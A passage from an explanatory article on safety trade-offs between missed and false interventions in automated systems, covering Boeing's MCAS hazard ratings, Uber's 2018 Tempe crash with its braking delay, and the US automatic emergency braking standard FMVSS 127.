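Investigators disagreed about the causes. The NTSB concluded that the sensor's vane had broken off after hitting something, most likely a bird, and objected that EAIB had left out the evidence for this. It also disputed EAIB's finding that flight crews lacked documentation on MCAS, since Boeing had sent information to all operators four months earlier. France's BEA, in *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, listed inappropriate crew actions alongside the damaged sensor and MCAS. Even if the crew could have saved the aircraft, a single broken vane had left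 them only a few minutes to do it.

### How rare a failure has to be

Manufacturers of large aircraft list the ways each function could fail, including by activating when it should not. They then rate the severity of each failure, and aviation regulators require more severe failures to be rarer. The current guidance is the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), or AC 25.1309-1B. It replaced a 1988 version that Boeing had used for the 737 MAX.

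| Class | Typical effect | Highest permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to be relied on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
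| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

These are averages over a typical flight. In addition, no single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophic failure. Failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent count as one.

The one-in-a-billion figure dates from Concorde's certification in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted such faults to cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up the risk from every possible fault was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 potentially catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them, which allowed each failure less than once in a billion hours.

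The choice of class greatly affects how often a failure is allowed to happen. Suppose 400 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, for a total of 1.2 million hours. A failure at the limit for "major" would happen 12 times a year, and one at the limit for "catastrophic" about once in 830 years.

### Why Boeing rated a false activation as "major"

Boeing rated a mistaken activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", for three reasons reported by the NTSB. Boeing expected pilots to notice the problem easily, because the trim wheel would turn, the column would become heavier and the aircraft's flight path would change. It calculated that they could level the aircraft with the column alone or with the trim switches. If the stabilizer kept moving, it expected them to recognise a runaway stabilizer and use the cutout switches.

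The pilots were thus the fallback when MCAS activated falsely. If that happened once in 100,000 hours, they would have to recover 9,999 times in 10,000 to keep the resulting crashes within the limit of one in a billion hours. On the three flights that the NTSB examined, only one crew recovered. Three flights are too few to estimate a recovery rate, but this result is hard to reconcile with a rate near 9,999 in 10,000.

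Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would. But it did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the test pilots had only the stabilizer movement to deal with. On the accident flights, the false reading that activated MCAS also set off the stick shaker, corrupted the captain's speed and altitude displays, and triggered alerts that the displays disagreed. On the Ethiopian flight, it also caused the autopilot to lower the nose to reach a falsely high minimum speed. A crew in this position has to work out which of several emergencies to deal with first.

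The assumed speed of pilots' responses was another weak point. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that a pilot would take "immediate action" to relieve a heavy control column. The Lion Air captain first trimmed against MCAS 11 seconds after it activated, and the Ethiopian captain, on EAIB's timeline, after 14 seconds. By then the first activation had already moved the stabilizer by its full amount. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator in 2012 and described the result as "catastrophic". The committee criticised Boeing for not classifying MCAS as critical to safety, a classification that would have led the FAA to examine it more closely.

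Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development. It first designed MCAS for high-speed flight, with a limit of about 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement. It later extended MCAS to low speeds, where the same movement has less effect on the aircraft, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. After a change in March 2016, Boeing had pilots reassess the hazards in a simulator and kept the hazard rating at "major".

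Because of that rating, Boeing did not have to carry out two detailed studies required for hazardous and catastrophic failures, according to KNKT's findings as reproduced by AirInsight. One traces the effects of each component's failure, and the other works back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Either might have drawn attention to the reliance on a single sensor. If Boeing had rated repeated false activations as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have excluded the design. According to the FAA's *Stabilizer Trim System* (2022), Boeing's safety analysis concluded that the changes to the trim system complied with all applicable regulations.

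### How Boeing and the regulators responded

Boeing told the NTSB that its assumptions about pilots followed FAA guidance and that it used them for all its aircraft. The NTSB agreed that they followed the guidance, which meant that other aircraft might have the same weakness. In September 2019 it made seven recommendations to the FAA, which included requiring Boeing and other manufacturers to consider how every alert that accompanies a failure affects the pilots' response, developing better methods of testing assumptions about pilots, and requiring cockpit systems that show which action is most urgent. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt stressed that the recommendations did not analyse the pilots' actions.

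KNKT put more emphasis on the aircraft. "The aircraft design should not have allowed this situation," it wrote, as ThePrint reported. The FAA's own review, *737 RTS Summary* (2022), lists the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated MCAS commands as the second.

The FAA's 2024 guidance is stricter than the earlier version about relying on pilots. Where safety depends on their response, the manufacturer should verify that the aircraft provides the necessary indications, that pilots will recognise them, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time. It should also consider what happens if they respond late or not at all. However, the FAA still does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of pilot error. If the indications are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the manufacturer can treat the correct response as certain.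 The calculation then leaves out crew error, so the result still depends on realistic tests.

### Three limits on MCAS

Boeing's redesign left MCAS on the aircraft but restricted it in three ways, which Boeing described in its response to the Lion Air report:

- MCAS activates only if both sensors agree. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, it switches off for the rest of the flight.
- It activates only once each time the measured angle of attack becomes too high.
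- Its total movement is limited so that the pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

The sensors differed by about 21 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one, so the comparison alone would have prevented every false activation on both. The comparison would not detect a fault that affects both sensors in the same way, such as ice jamming both vanes. MCAS could then still activate, but the other two restrictions, which do not depend on detecting the false reading, would limit it to one activation with less force than the pilots can apply.

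An advisory board reviewed the new design for the FAA. The board asked Boeing for the final fault trees for MCAS, which are diagrams of the combinations of failures that could make it malfunction (*737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022). The FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020.

### What is lost when MCAS switches itself off

Like 2-out-of-2 voting in a reactor trip system, comparing two sensors reduces false activations but makes MCAS unavailable more often. Suppose each sensor fails by reading too high once in 100,000 flight hours. With one sensor, MCAS would activate falsely at that rate. With two, it would activate falsely only if both failed in the same hour, which would happen once in 10 billion hours if the failures were independent. But a failure of either would switch MCAS off, about once in 50,000 hours. A third sensor would let the computers outvote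 a faulty one and keep MCAS running.

When MCAS is off, the aircraft handles less well at high angles of attack, which airline pilots rarely reach. If they did so once in 10,000 flight hours, independently of sensor faults, MCAS would be off at a high angle of attack in about one hour in 500 million. Even then, the pilots would have working controls and could lower the nose themselves. European regulators tested the aircraft without MCAS before allowing it back into service and found that it remained stable. A missing activation was therefore much less dangerous than a false one, so it made sense to switch MCAS off whenever its data were in doubt.

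A false angle-of-attack reading can still set off the stick shaker and corrupt the speed display, which weakens the assumption of independence. A distracted crew that sees the wrong airspeed is more likely to fly too slowly, just when MCAS is unavailable. In its guidance, the FAA asks manufacturers to account for such links when they combine the probability of a failure with that of the conditions that make it dangerous, and to tell the crew when a failure has reduced the safety margins. On the redesigned 737 MAX, a warning light shows the pilots that MCAS is off.

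## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: a delay added to reduce false alarms

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was testing the car, a modified Volvo XC90, with one employee in the driver's seat to supervise it. Uber's engineers worried that the car would intervene needlessly, as MCAS later did. When the software detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second in case the alarm was false. In Tempe, it correctly detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and the delay took up one of those seconds.

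### The last 5.6 seconds

The software used radar, lidar and cameras to classify each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along the lane, and it treated objects classified as "other" as stationary. It assigned no goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, so it could use only their observed movement to predict that they would cross.

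Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs what happened as the car approached Herzberg at about 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
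| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it stopped using her earlier positions, leaving it with only one position when it needed at least two to detect that she was walking across the road. When it kept a classification long enough to use her earlier positions, it predicted that the "vehicle" or "bicycle" would stay in the lane next to the car's. The software planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds before impact, that was no longer possible, and the software identified an emergency.

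Jaywalkers were a foreseeable hazard. Uber trained its operators to watch for them, and the test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, according to the NTSB's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### What the car did in an emergency

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking above 7 m/s² or jerk (the rate at which braking increases) above 5 m/s³. At that jerk, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s².

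In an emergency, the software held back any planned braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it rechecked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this "action suppression". IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes the car as alerting the operator at this point, but the NTSB found that it gave no alert when suppression began.

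If the hazard was still there after the one-second delay, the car braked as hard as the two limits allowed, provided that would prevent the collision. If it would not, the car sounded an alert and slowed gently, rather than braking fully to make the impact less severe.

A stationary obstacle that the car cannot steer around illustrates the combined effect. At 43 mph, a car that keeps to both limits needs about 39 m to stop. If the software identifies the obstacle at 40 m, the car brakes and stops in time. If it identifies the obstacle at 38 m, the situation counts as an emergency, and the car travels another 19 m during the one-second delay. It then cannot stop within the limits, so it only slows gently. Had it braked within the limits from the start, it would have hit the obstacle at about 9 mph. Waiting could help only if the alarm was false, the obstacle moved, the software found a way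 around it or the operator stepped in.

### How fast the car would have hit her

At 43 mph, or 19.2 m/s, a car covers about 23 m in 1.2 seconds. To stop at 7 m/s² it needs

19.2² / (2 × 7) ≈ 26 m,

so the car was about 3 m too close to stop within Uber's braking limit, even if the brakes had reached 7 m/s² instantly. It could still have slowed a great deal. After braking at a rate b over a distance d, a car that started at speed v is travelling at √(v² − 2bd), which here is about 6.8 m/s, or 15 mph.

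With the jerk limit, braking builds up too slowly to achieve this. The speed lost after t seconds is ½ × 5 × t², which is only 3.6 m/s (8 mph) after 1.2 seconds. The table compares the possible responses, assuming the car was travelling at a steady 43 mph when it began to brake.

| Response 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| Braking at once at 9 m/s², about the most the car could do on that road | Stops about 2.5 m short |
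| Braking at once at 7 m/s² | 15 mph |
| Braking up to 7 m/s², with jerk limited to 20 m/s³ | 22 mph |
| Braking up to 7 m/s², with jerk limited to 5 m/s³ | 34 mph |
| What happened | 39 mph |

The stop in the top row depends on the brakes responding within about a tenth of a second. In the last row, the car slowed from 43 to 39 mph for a right turn planned at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg. Allowing for that slowing would lower the 34 mph figure to about 30.

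An impact at 15 mph has about 15% of the energy of one at 39 mph. Braking can also give a pedestrian time to get clear. If the car had braked at 7 m/s², it would have reached the point of impact more than half a second later, and someone walking at 1.4 m/s would have gone another 0.8 m in that time.

When suppression ended, 0.2 seconds remained before impact. Full braking at that point would have reduced the impact speed by about 2 mph. The alert sounded, but the data do not show whether the gentle slowing began before the operator touched the wheel.

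### What the delay was for

Uber told the NTSB that it introduced action suppression because false alarms could cause "unnecessary extreme maneuvers". In the spring of 2018, KQED reported that, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings, the car did not perform emergency braking under computer control, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". Brad Templeton's blog post *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* gives a second-hand account that an order for a smoother ride came before a demonstration for Uber's new chief executive.

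Unnecessary hard braking is dangerous because the driver behind may not stop in time. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not report how many of those 25 followed unnecessary braking.

Waiting can filter out false alarms effectively if most of them are brief. Suppose the software raises 10,000 emergency alarms, of which 100 are real, and 95% of the false ones disappear within a second. If the car brakes immediately, 1% of its emergency stops are justified. If it waits a second, 495 false alarms remain along with the 100 real ones, so about 17% of its stops are justified. The delay prevents more than 9,000 needless stops, but it also gives the car one second less to respond to each of the 100 real emergencies, which by Uber's definition were already too close for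 the car to stop within its limits.

*Fast or Accurate?* (2022) uses the crash as an example of a badly handled trade-off between the speed and accuracy of a decision, because the car did not resolve conflicting sensor data in time to brake. The additional second did not improve accuracy, since the software classified Herzberg as a bicycle in the car's path both at the start of that second and at the end.

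The car could have started to brake while the software rechecked. Even under the 5 m/s³ jerk limit, one second of braking would have cut its speed by 2.5 m/s, or a little under 6 mph. If the alarm had proved false, the software could have released the brakes. Passengers would have felt a jolt, but this would have been much less disruptive than a full emergency stop.

Uber's decision not to brake when a crash was unavoidable is harder to defend. In Elkan's rule for setting a threshold, the loss from a miss is the extra harm from not intervening. Here, that is the difference in harm between a 39 mph impact and a slower one, which is above zero even when some impact is certain. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre might be reasonable in a system under development, but found that ruling out braking for unavoidable crashes made the tests more dangerous.

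### Why Volvo's own brakes were off

The XC90 came from the factory with a separate collision warning and automatic emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but this system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB two reasons. Both companies' radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals, and the car's brake module was not designed to choose between braking commands from two systems.

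A Simplex system avoids the second problem because its decision module determines which controller is in charge. In Uber's car, the untrusted controller was driving and the established one, Volvo's, was switched off. Volvo's system would brake to soften a collision, and Uber's software did not provide that protection.

Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg might have walked. Its system would have warned a driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing gave her time to get out of its path, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the real car was travelling slightly above 43 mph, the highest speed at which the pedestrian system was meant to work. However, when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed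 course, the standard Volvo either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

### An operator who was looking down

With Volvo's system off and Uber's own braking restricted, the operator was the main fallback. Uber required her to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and camera footage showed her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked only afterwards.

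She told the NTSB that she had instead been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let operators log unusual events, but its records showed no interaction at that time. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) reports her claim that Uber had told her to monitor a work messaging channel continuously, while Uber maintained that she was to do so only when she wasn't driving. She also believed that an automatic braking system was on.

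The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, with Herzberg about 74 m ahead. If full braking had begun within the next 1.9 seconds, the car would have stopped before reaching her.

That calculation depends on the operator noticing Herzberg long before the software identified an emergency. The one-second delay was much too short for a handover. The operator began steering about a second after looking up. Someone who first noticed the danger when suppression began and reacted as quickly would have taken control about 4 m before impact. Uber also expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent. Operators couldn't know whether the car was about to brake by itself, and if they waited to find out, they could easily wait too long.

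People get worse at noticing a machine's failures as those failures become rarer, which the NTSB calls "automation complacency". The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. Uber had put two people in each car until the autumn of 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the footage. Even so, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed nine of them. Uber therefore had evidence before the crash that its fallback, the human operator, was unreliable.

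Macrae (2022), in *Sociotechnical Risk and Autonomous Systems*, calls this kind of reliance on constant human attention a "vigilance dependency". He calls action suppression a "disruption amplifier" because it let a manageable problem become critical.

### Cause and responsibility

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

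*What's my role?* (Ryan and colleagues, 2024) reports that prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and that the company settled a civil case with Herzberg's family. The operator was the only party indicted. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* questions whether Uber had supported her well enough for her to bear the moral responsibility. The NTSB's finding on cause does not settle that question, because the agency does not assign blame.

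### Did removing the delay cause more false alarms?

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with two people in each car and a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. It had also changed the software and the braking:

- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk.
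- Uber shortened the suppression period in stages and then removed it.
- The car could brake in an emergency even if it could not prevent the crash, and the jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system had priority.

Uber also said it had reduced the delay between detecting something and acting on it, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Uber details why its driverless SUV killed a pedestrian* (2018).

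Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software and reported that it identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Slowing at about 2.5 m/s² from that point would have been enough to stop, so there would have been no emergency and no emergency braking to suppress. The result is encouraging, but it comes from Uber's own simulation of a crash its engineers had already studied.

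Uber told the NTSB that removing suppression, together with its other changes, had not increased false alarms at speeds of up to 25 mph. This is weak evidence that the delay had been unnecessary at 45 mph, the top speed in Tempe. A car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 9 m to stop from 25 mph and about 29 m from 45 mph, so at 45 mph the software has to judge objects more than three times as far away and predict further ahead. It also has to decide immediately about many ambiguous objects that it could observe for longer at 25 mph.

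The new tests also took place on a single one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. The improved tracking may have prevented some false alarms, which would hide any increase caused by removing the delay. Uber's statement, as the NTSB reports it, includes neither a mileage nor a count of false alarms. By the 3/p rule, even 1,000 miles without a needless emergency stop would support only a rate below about one per 330 miles. Testing directly for false braking at higher speeds, as US regulators later required for automatic emergency braking, would provide better evidence.

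## Automatic emergency braking: a rule that tests misses and false braking

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has not braked, or adds force when the driver has braked too gently, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Almost every new car in the United States has it. Braking hard for something harmless can itself cause a crash, which was also the concern behind Uber's one-second delay. In 2024 NHTSA issued a standard, FMVSS 127, that includes tests for both misses and false braking.

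### How the system decides when to brake

The basic measure is time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. A car travelling at 80 km/h (50 mph) towards a stationary one 40 m ahead would hit it in 1.8 seconds. The system also needs enough evidence that the object is real and in the car's path. Radar measures distance and speed well but can mistake a metal plate for a vehicle, so many cars brake hard only if a camera also recognises the object or if it persists over several measurements.

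The system usually warns the driver first, then brakes partially, then brakes fully. A needless warning does much less harm than a needless emergency stop, so by Elkan's rule the system should warn at a much lower probability of danger than it needs for an emergency stop. The early stages also give it time to collect more evidence.

Braking from speed v to a stop at a rate b takes a distance of v²/(2b), so the brakes must come on when the time to collision is at least

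v / (2b).

A car braking at 9 m/s², about the most it can manage on a dry road, has to start 0.6 seconds before it would hit an obstacle at 40 km/h and 1.2 seconds before at 80 km/h. Steering around the obstacle by moving 2 m sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds at either speed. Below about 58 km/h, the system can therefore wait until the driver can no longer swerve. At higher speeds, it has to brake while the driver can still swerve, including in some cases where the driver was about to.

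Suppose a car at 80 km/h comes within 1.3 seconds of a stationary one on 1,000 occasions, and the driver would swerve in time on 990 of them. A system that brakes fully at 1.3 seconds prevents all ten crashes but brakes needlessly 990 times. Suppose a second system waits until 0.8 seconds, when nearly all of those 990 drivers are already steering away, and brakes only 20 times, ten of them needlessly. All ten crashes still happen, but the impact speed is 47 km/h instead of 80, which reduces the energy to about a third. Better sensors can reduce braking for phantom obstacles, but they cannot detect what a driver is about to do.

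### What a car must avoid

FMVSS 127 applies to passenger vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. Its text, in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires the system to operate between 10 and 145 km/h (6 and 90 mph) for a vehicle ahead and between 10 and 73 km/h (6 and 45 mph) for a pedestrian. On a test track, the car must avoid touching the target at any speed in these ranges:

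| Target | Car's speed, km/h | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary vehicle | 10–80, or 70–100 if the driver also brakes | Day |
| Vehicle moving at 20 km/h | 40–80, or 70–100 if the driver also brakes | Day |
| Vehicle 12–40 m ahead that brakes at 0.3–0.5 g | 50 or 80, with and without the driver braking | Day |
| Adult crossing from the right at walking pace | 10–60 | Day and dark |
| Adult crossing from the left at 8 km/h | 10–60 | Day |
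| Child stepping out from behind parked cars | 10–50 | Day |
| Adult standing in the road | 10–55 | Day and dark |
| Adult walking along the road | 10–65 | Day and dark |

In tests where the driver also brakes, the testers press the pedal about one second after the warning, hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g. That is less than half the deceleration possible on a dry road, and the system has to supply the rest of the braking.

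A car fails if it touches the test target even once. Manufacturers wanted to pass with, for example, five successes in seven runs, but NHTSA refused in its reply to their petitions, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The test conditions are otherwise favorable, with a dry, straight, almost level track, no rain or fog, and no low sun in front of or behind the car. A pass therefore provides little evidence about the miss rate on a wet road.

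If the system detects a fault or a blocked sensor that would keep it from meeting the standard, it must turn on a warning light. The driver can continue without its full protection, so the system fails open. Unlike F-16 pilots with Auto GCAS, most drivers will not be able to switch the system off, with exceptions that include police cars, towing and some off-road driving. This restriction prevents drivers from disabling the system out of annoyance, but it also prevents them from turning it off when it keeps braking falsely.

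### Two tests for false braking

In one test, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those road crews lay over trenches. The plate measures 2.4 by 3.7 m and is 25 mm thick. In the other, the car drives at the same speed between two parked cars 4.5 m apart. Testers run each test with and without pressing the brake pedal, because a system that adds to the driver's braking could also overreact to a light press.

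The car passes if the system adds less than 0.25 g to whatever braking the driver applies. The standard sets no separate limit on how long the added braking lasts, so a car could brake at 0.24 g for the last two seconds before the plate, slowing from 80 to 63 km/h for no reason, and would still pass.

NHTSA chose these situations because it believed they were the most common and involved known engineering problems, but acknowledged that they were "certainly not comprehensive". The track rules also exclude bridges and overhead signs, which are well-known sources of misleading radar reflections.

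Suppose testers run each of the four combinations five times and the car never brakes falsely. By the rule used for reactor trip systems, 20 successes show with 95% confidence that the car would brake falsely in fewer than about 14% of encounters with plates and parked cars like those on the track. The 20 runs cover only about 1.4 miles, counting each from five seconds before the obstacle. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so one false emergency stop per million miles would mean more than 3 million a year. Showing that a car's rate was below one per million miles would take about 3 million miles without a false stop. The track tests can reveal a gross weakness in a design, but they cannot measure how often cars brake falsely in ordinary traffic.

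### Would avoiding every touch cause more false braking?

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents manufacturers, argued in its petition that the rule would make systems brake earlier, which would cause more false braking and lead following drivers to hit the braking cars. Toyota added that no system can predict what the driver ahead intends to do. NHTSA called these objections largely speculative because the petitioners had no data on how much false braking would increase. But NHTSA also had too little data to estimate the current rate of false braking, and it assumed in its analysis that the rule would not change that rate.

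The rule could still be worthwhile if that assumption is wrong. NHTSA estimates the rule's benefits at 17 to 21 times its costs. At the lower figure, extra false braking would have to cancel about 94% of the benefits before the rule stopped being worthwhile. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) gives the expected benefits as at least 360 lives saved and more than 24,000 injuries prevented each year.

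That comparison does not show that this version of the rule is the best one. Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. NHTSA calculated that allowing this in pedestrian crashes would cause an additional 2,192 minor injuries, 31 moderate injuries, three serious injuries and one death a year, a loss of 4.9% of the rule's benefits for pedestrians. A fairly small reduction in false braking could in principle offset that loss.

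This change probably would not reduce false braking much, though. A car braking at 9 m/s² needs only 0.43 m to slow from 10 km/h to a stop. If a car approaching at 60 km/h were allowed to touch the target at 10 km/h, it could start braking just 0.026 seconds later. The Alliance cited tests in which the time to collision at which cars began to brake varied by at least 0.15 seconds. The allowance might help a manufacturer whose car just grazes the target on a bad run, but lowering the maximum test speeds, which the Alliance also requested and NHTSA refused, would do much more to permit later braking.

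### Where the rule stands

The November 2024 reply to the petitions clarified the warning signals and corrected one pedestrian test but did not change the main requirements. The Alliance's president called the reply "a disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers. On 17 January 2025, the Alliance asked a federal appeals court in Washington to review the rule. The court put the case on hold the next month, after the new Trump administration ordered a review of recent regulations. Harris and colleagues reported in April 2026 that the case was still on hold.

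On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* calls this an extension in its title, but the change is still a proposal, open for public comment for 60 days after publication. The current deadlines remain in force until NHTSA adopts it. The proposal also clarifies the tolerances on test speeds and adds a procedure for checking that cars detect their own malfunctions. NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking, which it lacked when it wrote the rule.

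NHTSA attributes the delay to early tests in which 2025 models still struggled to avoid contact at high speed and in low light. Two years earlier, the agency had been more optimistic. One car, priced below the market average, had avoided contact in all of its tests except three of five runs behind a braking vehicle, where it touched the target at about 5 km/h or less. The two accounts are compatible, because one good car can show that the standard is achievable even if most manufacturers are not close to meeting it.

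Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of safety organisations and insurers, calls the delay unnecessary in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). It notes that manufacturers already had more than five years to comply and that 90% of new cars have some form of automatic braking. The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), most manufacturers fitted the systems under a 2016 voluntary agreement, which a car could satisfy by slowing by 10 mph in a single test at 12 or 25 mph. IIHS, an insurer-funded research institute that helped broker the agreement, adds that many current systems perform far better than the agreement required.

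### Reports of unexpected braking

Under FMVSS 127, NHTSA handles most false braking through defect investigations and recalls. The Alliance objected that recalls are unfair when the false braking is a side effect of the rule's own requirements. NHTSA replied that false braking varies too much for a fixed test, and that a manufacturer must fix an unreasonable risk whatever caused it. Regulators therefore mostly look for misses before a car goes on sale and for false braking afterwards.

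NHTSA opened two such investigations in February 2022. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) began with 354 complaints about an estimated 416,000 Teslas, and NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022) began with 278 complaints and six reported crashes among about 1.7 million Hondas. Both investigations grew, and the table uses later counts from NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), Carrier Management (2024) and, for a separate Honda case, NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*.

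| Cars | Number of cars | Reports | Reports per 1,000 cars | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 695,000 | 25,900 | 37 | 0 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | About 3 million | 2,876 | 1 | 47 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 1.6 | 3 |

NHTSA closed the Tesla case on 29 June 2026. In April 2024 it upgraded the CR-V and Accord case to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can demand a recall. That case also included 93 reports of incidents with injuries.

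The table counts reports, so it does not show that Teslas brake falsely 37 times as often as CR-Vs. Nearly all the Tesla reports came from the manufacturer's own records, and companies may collect and count complaints differently. The Tesla case also arose from complaints about driver assistance, which includes cruise control that brakes by itself, so some of the braking was probably not emergency braking. None of the 25,900 Tesla reports involved a crash, while about one in 61 of the CR-V and Accord reports did. Honda's systems may have braked harder, or Honda owners may have reported mainly the worst events.

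Some reports may also describe justified braking. According to *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, NHTSA's summary of the CR-V and Accord case, Honda suggested that some customers did not properly understand the system and its limits. A driver who already plans to steer around a slowing car may well consider the braking false, even though the engineer who set the threshold does not.

The evidence that the systems prevent crashes is much stronger. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which NHTSA and manufacturers pool their data, reported in 2025 that automatic braking reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 46% in cars from 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in cars from 2021 to 2023. It reduced crashes with pedestrians and cyclists by only about 9%. These figures leave out most of the harm from false braking, because a car that stops needlessly is usually the one that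 gets hit.

Still, roughly one US car in 200 hits the vehicle ahead each year. At that rate, 3 million cars without automatic braking would have 15,000 such crashes a year, and halving them would prevent 7,500. The 47 crashes in the main Honda case accumulated over several years. Even if the true number were 100 times higher, the system would have prevented more crashes than it caused.

### Faults and misreadings

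Manufacturers use different international standards for false braking depending on its cause. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a software bug that wrongly operates the brakes. Engineers treat unintended braking as a hazard in its own right and rate it in each driving situation for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3, where C3 is the hardest to control). They add the three numbers to find the automotive safety integrity level. A total of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, which requires the strictest development and testing. The level D target for dangerous random hardware failures is below one in 100 million hours.

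A fault that makes a car brake fully on a busy motorway is a level D hazard, because people could die (S3), cars spend much of their time on such roads (E4), and fewer than 90% of following drivers could avoid a collision (C3). An independent monitor could cut off the braking after the car had lost a certain amount of speed. If that reduced the ratings to S2 and C2, the remaining hazard would be level B. But the monitor would also cut off the braking in a real emergency. A car that must stop from 80 km/h under FMVSS 127 cannot have a low limit on how much speed the braking can remove, so its designers have to make the fault itself rarer.

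A missed braking event often gets a much lower level, or none, because the driver is still responsible for braking. The analysis therefore puts more weight on preventing a false intervention than on preventing a miss, as the designers of Auto GCAS did.

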